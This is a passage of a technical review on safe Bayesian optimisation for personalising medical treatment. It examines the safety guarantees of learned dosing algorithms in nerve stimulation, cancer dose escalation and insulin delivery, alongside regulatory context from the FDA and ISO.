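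One remedy is to treat time as another input. A spatio-temporal kernel multiplies the usual kernel by a factor that shrinks as two measurements get farther apart in time:

$$k\big((x,t),(x',t')\big) = \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{(t-t')^2}{2\ell_{\text{time}}^2}\right)$$

Here $\ell_{\text{time}}$ is a length-scale for time, roughly how long it takes for the response to change much. Take the earlier patient with a single score of 1.5 at 1 mA, and the same prior and noise as before. If $\ell_{\text{time}}$ is 30 days and the patient gives no further scores, the model's prediction for 1 mA changes as follows:

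| Days since the score | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower bound for β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.49 | 0.10 | 1.29 |
| 7 | 1.45 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| 14 | 1.33 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 30 | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.69 |

The lower bound reaches zero after about 20 days, so even the current the patient has tried is no longer certified. With a time length-scale of 90 days, this would take 59 days. The chosen length-scale therefore determines how often the patient must return for a new test.

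*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* (2018) used a spatio-temporal kernel for states whose safety changes over time. Its guarantee again requires a bound on the function's norm, which must also cover changes over time.

Li, Zagorowska and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel*, add an explicit speed limit. Their algorithm, TVSafeOpt, assumes that the user knows a number $L(t)$ for every time step such that

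$$|g(x,t+1) - g(x,t)| \le L(t) \quad \text{for every setting } x$$

In each round, the algorithm widens its old bounds by the speed limit and then combines them with the bounds from the latest data. It certifies a setting $x'$ only if some setting $x$ in the previous safe set satisfies

$$l(x) - L_x\,|x-x'| - L(t) \ge 0$$

where $L_x$ is the usual Lipschitz constant for changes in the setting. Any setting can lose its certificate, including those in the starting set. If no certified settings remain, the algorithm stops.

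For example, suppose the lower bound at 1 mA is 0.9 points today and the margin can change by at most 0.1 points a day. That limit alone keeps 1 mA certified for eight days without a new score, rather than nine, because the rule holds one day's change in reserve.

Under the theorem, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every certified setting is safe at every time step. The user must supply a norm limit, a slope limit and now a speed limit. A slow illness may have a plausible speed limit, but a new drug or a shifted electrode can change the response overnight. If the margin could fall by 2 points in a day, $L(t)$ would have to be 2. In the example the margin is never above 2 points, so practically nothing could stay certified. With a smaller $L(t)$, the guarantee would not cover the day the patient starts the drug.

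A designer could instead add the patient's medication to the model as another input. But Li and colleagues point out that existing safety proofs of this kind treat each value of the extra input as a separate problem with its own starting set. They also mention a method that restarts from a backup when it detects a change, but warn that it may not react reliably.

Li and colleagues first tested TVSafeOpt on an artificial problem in which the safe region moved back and forth, so the only starting setting was sometimes unsafe. SafeOpt kept treating that setting as safe, while TVSafeOpt allowed for it becoming unsafe. The second test used a model of a gas compressor station with changing demand and gradual wear. The share of unsafe settings in TVSafeOpt's safe sets was 73.9% lower than in SafeOpt's, but its sets covered 40.0% less of the truly safe region. Since some unsafe settings remained,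 either the theorem's assumptions did not all hold in this test or its bounds failed. Li and colleagues suggest medical dosing as a possible application, but did not test the algorithm on patients or a patient model.

### Slight and fatal violations

SafeOpt's theorem limits the probability of any violation, whether a moment of discomfort or a fatal dose. It limits how bad a violation can be only through the norm limit, which in the stimulation example allows a margin of −2 points, the worst possible score.

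Medical device manufacturers use a different concept of risk. The international standard, ISO's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A flat 1% limit on the probability of harm ignores severity, so it would allow a 0.1% chance of paralysis and forbid a 5% chance of brief tingling, even though the tingling may be acceptable and the paralysis may not.

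The standard requires the manufacturer to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify an acceptable level. It leaves the decision to use a device on a particular patient to those involved in the treatment, who have to weigh the remaining risk against the expected benefit. To use $\delta$ in such an assessment, a manufacturer would also have to know how often a violation leads to harm and how serious the harm is. The companion guidance, ISO's *Medical devices* (2020), covers risks whose probability nobody can estimate. The chance that a norm limit is wrong for a given patient may well be one of them.

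A designer can make SafeOpt account partly for severity by giving each kind of harm its own constraint and failure probability. With the numbers from the earlier stimulation example, after one trial, a 5% failure probability for discomfort requires a scaling factor of 5.26, and a 0.001% failure probability for injury requires 7.26, which is a modest increase. But the injury constraint needs a quantity that changes measurably before the injury happens, and a comfort score may not.

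A simpler option is to place the threshold well short of serious harm, so that a violation is only a warning. This works only if the harm develops gradually, unlike the quadrotor's crash.

### The cost of staying inside the safe set

Undertreatment does not violate the safety constraint, even if the certified currents don't help the patient. The FDA does count it as a hazard, because too little treatment can harm a patient, as can too much.

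Under the rigorous rule, the second trial in the earlier example raised the highest certified current by about 0.24 mA, to 1.48 mA. If each later trial adds the same amount, a patient who needs 2.5 mA must go through five more trials before the clinician may use that current. With one appointment a week, the patient would spend more than a month on treatment that is too weak.

Whether such caution is worthwhile depends on what happens to the patient during the search. Suppose that each week without effective treatment carries a 0.5% risk of a serious complication, and that a cautious search takes ten weeks while a bolder one takes four. The six extra weeks add a risk of about 3%. If the bolder search raises the risk of an equally serious injury from 0.1% to 1%, it is still safer overall. A comparison based only on $\delta$ would favour the cautious search.

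If a designer made a minimum benefit one of the constraints, the starting set would have to contain a setting that already provides that benefit, and a patient who has such a setting may not need the search.

TVSafeOpt stops when no certified settings remain, which could be dangerous for a patient who depends on a continuous infusion. The FDA describes a gentler response to a fault such as a disconnected sensor, in which the device alerts the user and keeps delivering the drug at a predetermined level.

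### Changing an algorithm after approval

As a safe set grows with the patient's data, the device comes to behave differently than it did when the regulator examined it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. If the device later needs a change, the manufacturer generally has to make a new submission.

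A US law of 2022 created an exception for changes that the manufacturer plans in advance. The manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. In its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), FDA recommends that the plan describe three things:

- the planned modifications
- the methods for developing, validating and introducing them
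- an assessment of their impact

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission for each one. The guidance applies to devices with artificial intelligence and is not legally binding.

For a learning stimulator, a shorter length-scale or a larger scaling factor seems like a change the manufacturer could plan for. It is less clear how FDA would treat a safe set that changes after every score, because the software stays the same while its decisions change. FDA gives no specific recommendations on machine learning in its guidance on closed-loop devices and asks manufacturers to discuss such algorithms with the agency. It adds that implanted neurostimulators may raise further questions, such as those about long-term use.

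Adaptive AI medical devices have little regulatory precedent so far. The trade publication Healthcare Dive reported around the end of 2024 that, according to an FDA official, the agency had not yet authorised any. Change control plans are also rare. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* describes a research letter by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who identified 794 AI-enabled devices that FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had an authorised plan.

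### Safeguards outside the theorem

Clinicians and manufacturers do not have to rely on the safe set alone. Each of the usual safeguards covers different premises:

| Safeguard | Failed premise that it covers |
|---|---|
| Fixed limits in the device | Wrong kernel or norm limit, delayed or cumulative effects |
| Clinician approval of each step | Unsuitable starting set, harm that the score misses, severity |
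| Stopping rule | Changed patient, miscalibrated model |
| Deadline for a benefit | Undertreatment |

FDA suggests fixed limits, including a maximum and a minimum dose, a maximum rate of change and a limit on the total over time. The total should include what the device has delivered but the body has not yet responded to. These limits apply whatever the model predicts. A maximum low enough for every patient would make the safe set unnecessary. But if the maximum is 2 mA and a patient tolerates only 1.6 mA, the patient's safety between 1.6 and 2 mA still depends on the model and the clinician.

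Requiring a clinician to approve each step can reduce the risk. For an engineer who is 95% sure of the assumptions, the risk calculated earlier was 6%. If the clinician caught 80% of the unsafe steps, it would fall to about 1.2%, provided that the clinician and the model tend to make errors on different steps. If both rely on the same comfort scores, they will often make the same errors. FDA also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated result without checking it. After nineteen good recommendations, a clinician may not look closely at the twentieth. Approving each step is also impossible for a device that adjusts itself every few seconds.

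A stopping rule ends the search when the data suggest a problem, such as a negative score or one far outside the model's band. It cannot prevent the first violation, and noise can trigger it. At a safe current with a true margin of 0.1 points and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, about 16% of scores will be negative. Waiting for two negative scores in a row reduces false alarms to about 2.5% for each pair of trials, but a patient who is in pain has to feel it twice before the search stops.

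Fixed limits, approval and stopping rules mostly make treatment more cautious, so they do little to prevent undertreatment and may make it worse. To address undertreatment, the clinician can set a deadline. If the patient has not improved after, say, six weeks inside the safe set, the clinician and the patient decide together whether to accept a larger step, try a different treatment or stop.

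## Brain and spinal cord stimulation: what the studies show

Electrical stimulation suits learned safe sets better than most treatments do because its effects often appear within seconds, a clinician can switch it off, and one patient can go through hundreds of trials. Researchers have tried learned safe sets on people with spinal cord injuries and on people with tremor.

Sui and colleagues (2018) used an algorithm called StageOpt to help a tetraplegic patient grip. In *Automated deep brain stimulation programming with safety constraints for tremor suppression* (2022), Sarikhani, Ferleger and colleagues adjusted brain implants using tremor measurements from a smartwatch. HdSafeBO, the algorithm in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems*, selected stimulation for a paraplegic patient's leg muscles.

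| | StageOpt | Smartwatch system | HdSafeBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a learned safe set | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Settings searched | Patterns on a 32-channel electrode array | Electrode contacts and voltage, up to 5 V | Patterns on a 16-contact array, and current |
| Meaning of "unsafe" | Below a safety threshold, for example painful | Severe side effect reported by the patient | Unsafe in the rating of the patient and therapists |
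| Starting set | Not stated | 1 V at each of four contacts | 132 trials with settings typical of the therapy |
| Scaling factor | Not stated | Not stated | 2, with the upper bound |
| Trials | 564 | 211 | 504, of which the algorithm chose 441 |
| Unsafe trials | 0 | Not stated | 3 |
| Comparison | Physician's best choice | Patient's existing clinical setting | Baseline muscle control |

### Two patients with spinal cord injuries

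StageOpt splits SafeOpt's search into two stages. The first only enlarges the safe set, and the second looks for the best setting inside it. The second stage can use comparisons, where the only feedback on benefit is whether the latest stimulation pattern was better than the previous one. Safety ratings still have to be numbers because the safety proof depends on them.

The tetraplegic patient did gripping exercises over ten weeks while the algorithm proposed stimulation patterns. The physicians were confident that the safe set had reached its full extent after 300 to 400 trials. After about 400 trials, the patterns worked better than the physician's best choice.

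It is hard to tell how much the safe set contributed to the patient's safety. StageOpt chose only the electrode pattern, while the researchers searched exhaustively through a narrow range of frequencies and amplitudes. Amplitude strongly affects whether stimulation hurts, so a narrow enough range might have prevented unsafe trials without any safe set. The paper also omits the clinical scaling factor, starting set and threshold, so readers cannot check whether the conditions of the safety theorem held.

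The theorem itself also seems to need a correction. Its scaling factor is

$$\beta_t = B + \sigma\sqrt{2\left(\gamma_{t-1} + 1 + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $B$ and $\gamma_{t-1}$ are the norm limit and the information term from the earlier formulas. The Gaussian process in the paper already uses $\sigma^2$ as its noise variance, so the posterior standard deviation shrinks with the noise. Multiplying the square root by $\sigma$ then counts this reduction twice.

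Suppose, as an extreme case, that there is only one candidate setting, the prior standard deviation and the norm limit are both 1, $\sigma$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is 0.01. After 99 measurements, the printed formula gives a factor of 1.45. The remaining error is almost entirely averaged noise, so a band of 1.45 standard deviations misses the true value about 15% of the time instead of at most 1%. In the earlier patient example, with a norm limit of 2, the printed formula gives 2.40 after the first trial. Without the extra $\sigma$ it gives 5.98, close to the 5.72 given by Fiedler and colleagues' formula.

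The paraplegic patient's trials were much shorter. Each one stimulated the spinal cord for 800 milliseconds while electrodes recorded the response of eight leg muscles. The aim was to activate one muscle strongly and the others as little as possible, which is called selectivity. Over a month, selectivity improved for seven of the eight muscles. The three unsafe settings caused large leg movements but no pain or injury.

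Three of the 441 settings were unsafe, a rate of 0.7%. HdSafeBO's theorem guarantees far less safety than this. It allows trials with only a 2.3% probability of being safe, as calculated earlier, so most of the protection must have come from elsewhere. The researchers allowed only electrode configurations consistent with clinical experience, and therapists supervised every trial. The algorithm also searches close to the best safe setting found so far.

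A simulated test where the algorithm controlled the muscles of a hand holding a bottle supports the same conclusion. Raising the scaling factor from 0 to 16 had little effect on performance or safety. With the upper bound, a factor of 16 excludes almost no settings, so the safe set did little to restrict the search in this task. The researchers warn that HdSafeBO could make more unsafe choices on a completely unexplored problem.

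### Tremor and a smartwatch

In deep brain stimulation, a surgeon implants electrodes in the brain and connects them to a pulse generator. A clinician then looks for settings that reduce symptoms such as tremor without causing tingling, muscle contractions or speech problems. Louie, Petrucci and colleagues (2021), in *Semi-automated approaches to optimize deep brain stimulation parameters in Parkinson’s disease*, used Bayesian optimisation for this search without the learned safety limits of SafeOpt. Cooper and Netoff (2022), in *Multidimensional Bayesian Estimation for Deep Brain Stimulation Using the SafeOpt Algorithm*, used SafeOpt but tested it on a simulated cost function.

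Sarikhani and colleagues' system automatically changed the settings of patients' implants. After each change, the patient did two short movement tasks, a smartwatch scored the tremor, and the patient rated any side effects from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). Fifteen people took part, nine with Parkinson's disease and six with essential tremor. In the first phase, a clinician set the highest permitted voltage for each of ten patients. In the second phase, a learned safe set replaced the clinician's limit for seven patients, two of whom had also been in the first phase.

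A setting entered the safe set if the upper confidence bound on its side-effect rating was below 3. A moderate muscle spasm was therefore not a violation. The researchers left out the Lipschitz constant and, because this makes the algorithm bolder, added their own limits on how far the voltage could rise in one step:

| Worst side effect so far | Largest increase with a single contact | Largest increase with a combination of contacts |
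|---|---|---|
| None | 1 V | 1.5 V |
| Mild | 0.5 V | 0 V |
| Moderate or severe | 0 V | 0 V |

These limits protect the patient even if the Gaussian process is wrong. If side effects get steadily worse with voltage, a single contact can cause a severe side effect only if the patient goes from none to severe within 1 V, or from mild to severe within 0.5 V. There was also an emergency shut-off.

The study does not meet the conditions of the safety theorem. The paper gives no norm bound from which to calculate a scaling factor. The researchers also fitted a quadratic curve to the patient's ratings and used it as the prior mean. This is a sensible way to reflect that side effects increase with voltage, but the proof requires a prior that does not depend on the same data.

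The search found settings that controlled tremor about as well as the patients' existing clinical settings. On a clinical scale with a maximum of about 30 points, the seven patients' tremor scores averaged 24 without stimulation, 6 with the clinical settings and 5 with the best automatic ones. Three patients preferred the automatic setting, one preferred the clinical setting and three had no preference.

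Sarikhani and colleagues report that the search with the learned safe set needed 17.7 settings on average, compared with 15.1 when a clinician set the limits and 25.2 for an earlier grid search in other patients. These averages cover only the first round, which tested single contacts. Six of the seven patients had a second round with combinations of contacts, which brought the average to about 30 settings per patient.

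### Experiments in rats

In *SAFE-OPT*, Cole, Connolly and colleagues (2024) tested a learned safe set in rats. Strong stimulation impaired the rats' performance in a spatial memory task, and the amplitude threshold for this impairment differed from rat to rat. Amplitudes above a rat's threshold counted as unsafe, and the algorithm had to find the highest safe amplitude.

The researchers built a simulation from data on one group of rats and used it to choose the best version of the algorithm. They then tested that version on new rats, alongside ordinary Bayesian optimisation without a safety constraint. SAFE-OPT found a suitable amplitude about as quickly as the ordinary method and never exceeded a rat's threshold.

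The animal experiment includes a comparison with an unconstrained search, which the human studies lack and which would be hard to justify in patients. But a version of the algorithm that performs well in a simulation of earlier rats is safe for a new rat only if the new rat responds similarly. The results support a tuned algorithm in this particular experiment and do not show that a norm limit held.

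*Real-time Bayesian optimization of deep brain stimulation for personalized cognitive control enhancement* reports a second rat experiment, in which the algorithm adjusted the stimulation amplitude after every trial to speed up responses in a rule-switching task. In all six rats, it settled on an amplitude above zero that shortened reaction times. These amplitudes were similar to those found in separate sessions that systematically covered the whole range.

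### When noise hides the response

Tremor is a convenient target because it can change a lot within seconds. Many other outcomes in neurology and psychiatry change only slightly relative to their trial-to-trial variation. In *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters*, Dastin-van Rijn and Widge (2025) asked whether Bayesian optimisation still works for such outcomes.

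They measured the strength of a response by its effect size, Cohen's $d$, which is the change in the average divided by the standard deviation. In one experiment with deep brain stimulation, reaction times improved with an effect size of 0.185. The improvement was highly statistically significant, but the standard deviation was more than five times as large. Measuring such an effect at a single setting, with a standard error half the size of the effect, takes about 117 trials.

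A literature search produced 42 results for stimulation and drugs, with an average effect size of 0.42. About a third were below 0.2. The researchers included only statistically significant effects, and only the largest when a study had several measurements of the same outcome. Typical effects are therefore probably smaller than this average.

The simulations used artificial patients whose response depended on the amplitude and duration of the stimulation pulses. Each patient had a curved safety boundary, since a long pulse at high amplitude delivers too much charge. The effect of the best setting ranged from 0.1 to 0.6 in steps of 0.1, with 20 patients at each level. This makes 120 patients, although the total in the paper is 240. Every search had eight sessions of 150 trials.

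The researchers tested five rules for choosing the next trial. They scored each search by the true benefit of its final recommendation, as a percentage of the best possible benefit. Above an effect size of 0.3, all five rules scored over 80%. At 0.2, the best rule scored about 70%. At 0.1, the best rule scored only 22%, and three of the rules did no better than choosing trials at random.

The searches often tested settings at the edges of the permitted range. An edge setting has measured neighbours on only one side, so its effect is more uncertain, and a rule that favours uncertain settings will keep selecting it. In the earlier stimulation example, the posterior standard deviation is 0.80 points for a current with one measured neighbour 1 mA away and 0.60 points for a current with one on each side. Edge trials are a poor use of a patient's time, because stimulation at the lower edges is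 too weak to help and stimulation at the safety boundary may be unpleasant.

Dastin-van Rijn and Widge made two changes:

- They replaced the usual kernel with an iterated Brownian bridge kernel, which makes the uncertainty zero at the edges, so exploring there has no value.
- They stretched the inputs so that the curved safety boundary coincided with the outer edge of the range, where the new kernel could take effect.

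With both changes, all five rules scored above 80% on average by the last session. At an effect size of 0.1, the best score rose from 22% to 70%.

The size of this improvement depends partly on how the researchers designed the simulated patients. The new kernel assumes a fixed response at the edges, and the simulated response really was zero at the lower edges and along the safety boundary. A patient who responds best just below the limit of tolerance would not fit this assumption. The optimiser also received the correct noise level. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge describe uncertainty at the edges as the primary cause of the poor results, but in their regression, the share of trials at the edges explained only 17% of the variation in performance.

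The study gave the optimiser the true safety boundary from the start, so it did not test learned safe sets. With a real patient the boundary is unknown, so the inputs cannot be stretched towards it. The remedy also conflicts with how SafeOpt explores, because the safe set would stop growing if the model had no uncertainty about the settings at the set's edge. A designer could use the new kernel to model the benefit and an ordinary one to model the constraint, but that combination would need to be tested.

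### What an absence of harm proves

Suppose a study treats $n$ patients and nobody comes to harm. If every patient has the same risk $p$, independently of the others, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on the risk is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Patients, none harmed | 95% upper limit on the risk |
|---|---|
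| 1 | 95% |
| 7 | 35% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

The true risk may be far below the limit. But treating ten patients without harm cannot rule out a 26% risk, because a treatment with that risk would harm nobody in about one of every twenty studies of ten patients.

The upper limit on the risk of a violation depends on whether we count trials or runs. If the trials were independent, StageOpt's 564 trials without a violation would limit the risk to 0.53% per trial. The theorem concerns whole runs, however, and the limit for a single run is much looser, at 95%. The two limits are consistent, because a risk of 0.53% per trial gives a 95% chance of at least one violation in 564 trials.

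Confirming a failure probability of at most 1% by counting alone would take 299 runs without a violation, each in a different patient. Even if none of the seven tremor patients had a severe side effect, the upper limit on the probability of one would be 35%. The paraplegic patient's run contained violations, so it would count as a failure under a whole-run guarantee, which HdSafeBO does not offer.

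Pooling the nine patients would not help much. They had different implants, algorithms and definitions of "unsafe", so they do not share a single risk. The seven tremor patients had also lived with their implants for more than two years and already had settings that suited them, so patients with newly implanted electrodes may react differently.

Researchers can learn more from a small study by checking the model's calibration as well as counting violations. With 564 trials, a calibration check could reveal a badly chosen kernel or noise level, though only for the settings the algorithm tried. Neither Sui and colleagues nor Sarikhani and colleagues report such a check.

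### Feasibility, benefit and safety

The studies provide good evidence that the method is feasible. The algorithms worked with real implants and noisy ratings, and they found useful settings in few enough trials for patients to complete.

The evidence for a benefit is weaker. In the tremor study's final examination, both the patient and the examiner knew whether the automatic or the clinical setting was active, and most patients were tested on the automatic setting first. The tetraplegic patient practised gripping for ten weeks, so some of the improvement over the physician's best choice may have come from practice. StageOpt's model also assumes that the patient does not change. For the paraplegic patient, the researchers measured muscle selectivity, which may not lead to better walking.

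None of the human studies supports a stated safety probability such as 99%. Two of the papers do not give the scaling factor they used with patients, and the third used a factor for which the theorem guarantees almost nothing. The studies' safety records reflect the whole setup, including the narrow amplitude range, the limits on voltage steps and the therapists in the room, so a clinic that adopted only the algorithm could not expect the same results.

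## Insulin and drug dosing: which guarantees are used

A clinician can switch off a stimulator but cannot take back a dose of insulin or chemotherapy once it is in the patient's body. Researchers limit the risk of such doses in several ways, not all of which give a probabilistic guarantee.

| Method | What it limits | Whom the limit covers | Data | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overdose control | Probability that the next dose is too high, often 25% | An average over the tolerated doses considered plausible | Side effects in earlier trial patients | Cancer trials in people |
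| Safe Bayesian optimisation | Probability that a dose causes low glucose | One patient, over repeated measurement noise | That patient's own glucose readings | Virtual patients |
| Policy test on stored data | Average harm from a new dosing policy | Patients or days like those in the records | Records from an earlier policy | Virtual patients |
| Learned controller with a limiter | Individual doses, by a fixed rule | No stated probability | The latest glucose readings | Virtual patients |

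### Overdose control in cancer trials

The first trial of a cancer drug in people usually starts with a low dose and raises it for later patients. Babb, Rogatko and Zacks (1998), in *Cancer phase I clinical trials*, proposed a rule for these increases. They define the tolerated dose as the dose at which a chosen share of patients, for instance a third, would have a serious side effect. Nobody knows this dose in advance, so the method starts from a prior distribution and updates it with each patient's result. The next patient receives the highest dose $x$ that satisfies

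$$P(\text{tolerated dose} < x \mid \text{data}) \le 0.25$$

Suppose the tolerated dose of an invented drug is 20, 30, 40 or 50 mg. The risk of a serious side effect is one third at the tolerated dose and proportional to the dose, so it is one half at 1.5 times the tolerated dose. (Real trials use a more flexible curve.) The trial starts at 20 mg, and none of the first three patients has a serious side effect.

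| Tolerated dose | Prior probability | Risk per patient at 20 mg | Chance of no side effect in three patients | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mg | 30% | 33% | 30% | 19% |
| 30 mg | 30% | 22% | 47% | 30% |
| 40 mg | 20% | 17% | 58% | 24% |
| 50 mg | 20% | 13% | 65% | 27% |

The probability that 30 mg is too high is now 19%, so the rule permits that dose. For 40 mg, the probability is 48%, so a limit of 50% would have allowed the trial to go straight from 20 to 40 mg. If one of the three patients had had a serious side effect, the probability for 30 mg would have been 35%, and the next patients would also have received 20 mg.

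In this model, a patient who receives 30 mg has a 31% chance of a serious side effect, and the chance would be 50% if the tolerated dose were really 20 mg. The 25% limit is therefore not the patient's risk of harm.

A limit of 1% would make the trial almost useless. The doctors could move to 30 mg only after 17 patients in a row had taken 20 mg without a serious side effect. Even if the tolerated dose were 50 mg, the chance of such a run would be less than 9%. Most patients would receive a dose that was probably too weak to help. Many people in these trials have advanced cancer and few other options, and many of the side effects are treatable, so they may accept a risk that would be unacceptable for a mild illness.

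The guarantee is Bayesian, so the 25% limit applies on average over the tolerated doses in the prior. If the tolerated dose in the example is actually 20 mg, there is a 30% chance that the first three patients have no serious side effect and the next patients receive too much.

The tolerated dose also describes a population, because a cancer trial learns from some patients which dose to give to others. A patient who breaks down the drug unusually slowly may react badly to a dose well below the tolerated dose. SafeOpt would instead learn one patient's limit from doses tried on that patient.

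Many cancer trials now use a related method, Bayesian logistic regression. It typically limits the probability that the next dose would cause a serious side effect in more than about a third of patients, often to the same 25%. The aim of such trials is also changing. The highest tolerated dose was a sensible target for traditional chemotherapy, but some newer drugs work equally well at lower doses. The FDA's 2024 guidance on dosing cancer drugs recommends comparing several doses instead of automatically choosing the highest tolerated one.

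### Insulin that has not acted yet

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, so they have to inject it or use a pump. Too little insulin leaves their blood glucose high, which damages organs over the years. Too much can cause unconsciousness or death within hours. The usual target range for blood glucose is 70 to 180 mg/dL, and a value below 54 mg/dL is dangerously low.

Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, report that rapid-acting insulin starts to work after about 10 to 15 minutes and has its strongest effect after one to two hours. The glucose sensor adds a delay because it measures glucose in the fluid under the skin instead of in the blood.

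Dosing from the current glucose reading alone is dangerous because earlier insulin may still be acting. In an invented example, a patient's glucose is 190 mg/dL and the target is 110. Each unit of insulin eventually lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL, so the patient needs 2 units. Half an hour after that dose, only a tenth of its effect has appeared and the reading is 182. A controller that uses only this reading calculates that the patient needs another 1.8 units.

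| Time after the first dose | Glucose with one dose | Glucose with both doses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 182 | 182 |
| 1 hour | 170 | 163 |
| 2 hours | 142 | 110 |
| 4 hours | 114 | 49 |
| 6 hours | 110 | 38 |

The table is for a patient who doesn't eat, and it leaves out the body's own defences against low glucose. Two hours after the first dose, glucose is at its target, so the second dose appears to have been exactly right. But much of the insulin has yet to act, and the controller cannot remove it. A rule that stops the pump at 70 mg/dL would therefore stop it too late.

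One remedy is to track the insulin on board, meaning insulin the patient has received that has not yet taken effect. At 30 minutes, 1.8 of the first 2 units are still on board. Subtracting them from the calculated need of 1.8 units gives a second dose of zero.

*In-silico evaluation of an artificial pancreas achieving automatic glycemic control* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that such a safeguard mattered for its controller. The controller had performed well in a standard simulator, but when it was tested on 100 virtual patients with large meals and errors in both the pump and the sensor, the patients had a high risk of low glucose. After the researchers added a calculator for the insulin on board and made the controller's caution adaptive, the virtual patients spent 86.0% of the time in the target range, with a low risk of low glucose.

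### Learning the dose for a meal

*Safe Bayesian Optimization using Interior-Point Methods* (Krishnamoorthy and Doyle, 2022) deals with the delay by making each trial, which is one meal with one dose of insulin, last six hours. The constraint value is the lowest sensor reading between the glucose peak after the meal and the end of the six hours, minus 70. Six hours would be long enough to show that the double dose in the earlier example is unsafe.

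The method certifies doses in much the same way as SafeOpt without a Lipschitz constant, but it chooses among them differently. It picks the dose that minimises

$$\alpha(x) - \tau\,\ln l(x)$$

Here $\alpha(x)$ is an optimistic estimate of how far glucose will stray from its target, $l(x)$ is the lower confidence bound on the constraint value, and $\tau$ is a small positive number. As $l(x)$ approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so the second term becomes a very large penalty that keeps the dose inside the safe set.

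The penalty adds little caution before that point. With $\tau = 0.1$, the value used in the experiments, the penalty rises by only about 0.7 as the lower bound falls from 10 to 0.01 mg/dL above the limit. The patient's protection therefore depends on the confidence bound.

The theorem has the same premises as SafeOpt's and states that each dose is safe with probability at least $1-\delta$. The underlying lemma covers all doses and meals at once, so the proof also supports a guarantee over the whole run for the single constraint on low glucose.

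In the experiment, ten virtual adults ate 15 identical meals with 80 g of carbohydrate. The first dose was 0.5 units, and the algorithm could choose doses up to 20 units. It found the best dose within five meals for every virtual adult. Sensor noise pushed some readings below 70 mg/dL, but the simulated blood glucose never fell that low. The algorithm of Berkenkamp and colleagues performed about equally well. According to Krishnamoorthy and Doyle, a conventional method, which weighs each dose by its probability of being safe, tried doses high enough to kill a real patient.

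A second paper, *Personalized Dose Guidance using Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Krishnamoorthy and Doyle, 2022), tested more varied meals in a simulation of ten adults who ate three times a day for three weeks. Meal sizes varied at random, and the algorithm was given the size of each meal and the starting glucose level. Glucose fell just below 70 mg/dL on five patient-days and never fell below 54.

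If each of these days had one unsafe meal, 5 of 630 meals (0.8%) were unsafe, which looks consistent with a failure probability of 1% per dose. But the five days belonged to two of the ten virtual patients, so 20% of the runs contained a violation. Neither paper gives the value of $\delta$ or the scaling factor in its experiments, so readers cannot compare these results with the theorem's probability.

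The second paper's main text defines the safe set with a factor of 1, although its theorem requires the larger calculated factor. With a factor of 1, even a correct model would give a bound that has a 16% chance of being too high at any given dose. The main formula also has the wrong sign on the penalty in the expression to be maximised, so a program that followed it would choose doses at the very edge of the safe set. The algorithm in the appendix has the correct sign and factor.

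Treating each meal as a separate six-hour trial is a strong assumption for a real patient. If the patient has a snack after three hours and takes more insulin, the readings reflect both doses. Exercise or illness can also change how much insulin the same meal requires. Krishnamoorthy and Doyle note that a starting dose of zero is safe, but it protects only against low glucose. A patient who regularly took no insulin with meals would have high glucose for hours.

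Krishnamoorthy and Doyle also tested the method on 50 virtual patients in a different simulator and continued the work in *Safe and Personalized Meal Bolus Calculator for Type-1 Diabetes Using Bayesian Optimization*.

### Testing a dosing policy on stored data

A hospital or a pump manufacturer may already have records from thousands of patient-days. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, use such records to test a new policy before anyone receives a dose from it. In outline, the method has three steps:

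1. Divide the records into two parts, and use one part to find a promising policy.
2. Use the other part to compute an upper confidence bound on the average harm from that policy.
3. Release the policy if the bound is below the permitted limit. Otherwise, report that no solution was found.

Suppose the limit is that low glucose may occur on at most 10% of days. If the second part of the records contains 1,000 independent days under the new policy, and low glucose occurred on 5% of them, a standard upper bound with 95% confidence is

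$$0.05 + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2 \times 1{,}000}} \approx 0.089$$

The policy passes. With only 200 days of data and the same observed rate of 5%, the bound would be 13.7%, so the policy would fail. It would fail because there was too little evidence, which wouldn't show that the policy was dangerous.

Records usually come from an older policy, so the analyst has to reweight them, as in the earlier example with two currents. If some days have a weight of 5, the formula's allowance for uncertainty becomes five times as large, and the analyst needs 25 times as many days to bring it back to its original size. A new policy that often chooses doses the old one rarely used is therefore very hard to approve.

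In a simulated diabetes example, Thomas and colleagues adjusted a calculator for mealtime insulin doses. They required that the new settings cause no more low glucose on average than the old ones. A conventional learning algorithm often returned settings that violated this requirement, while their method did so no more often than the permitted rate.

This guarantee is frequentist, meaning that over many fresh sets of records, at most 5% of attempts would release a policy whose average harm was above the limit. It places no limit on a single dose. It also applies to only one test, so an analyst who keeps trying new policies on the same records until one passes brings back the selection effect.

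An average can also hide harm to a subgroup. Suppose a clinic treats 90 adults and 10 children, and all of them spend 4% of the day with low glucose. A new policy reduces this to 3% for the adults but raises it to 10% for the children. The new average is

$$0.9 \times 3\% + 0.1 \times 10\% = 3.7\%$$

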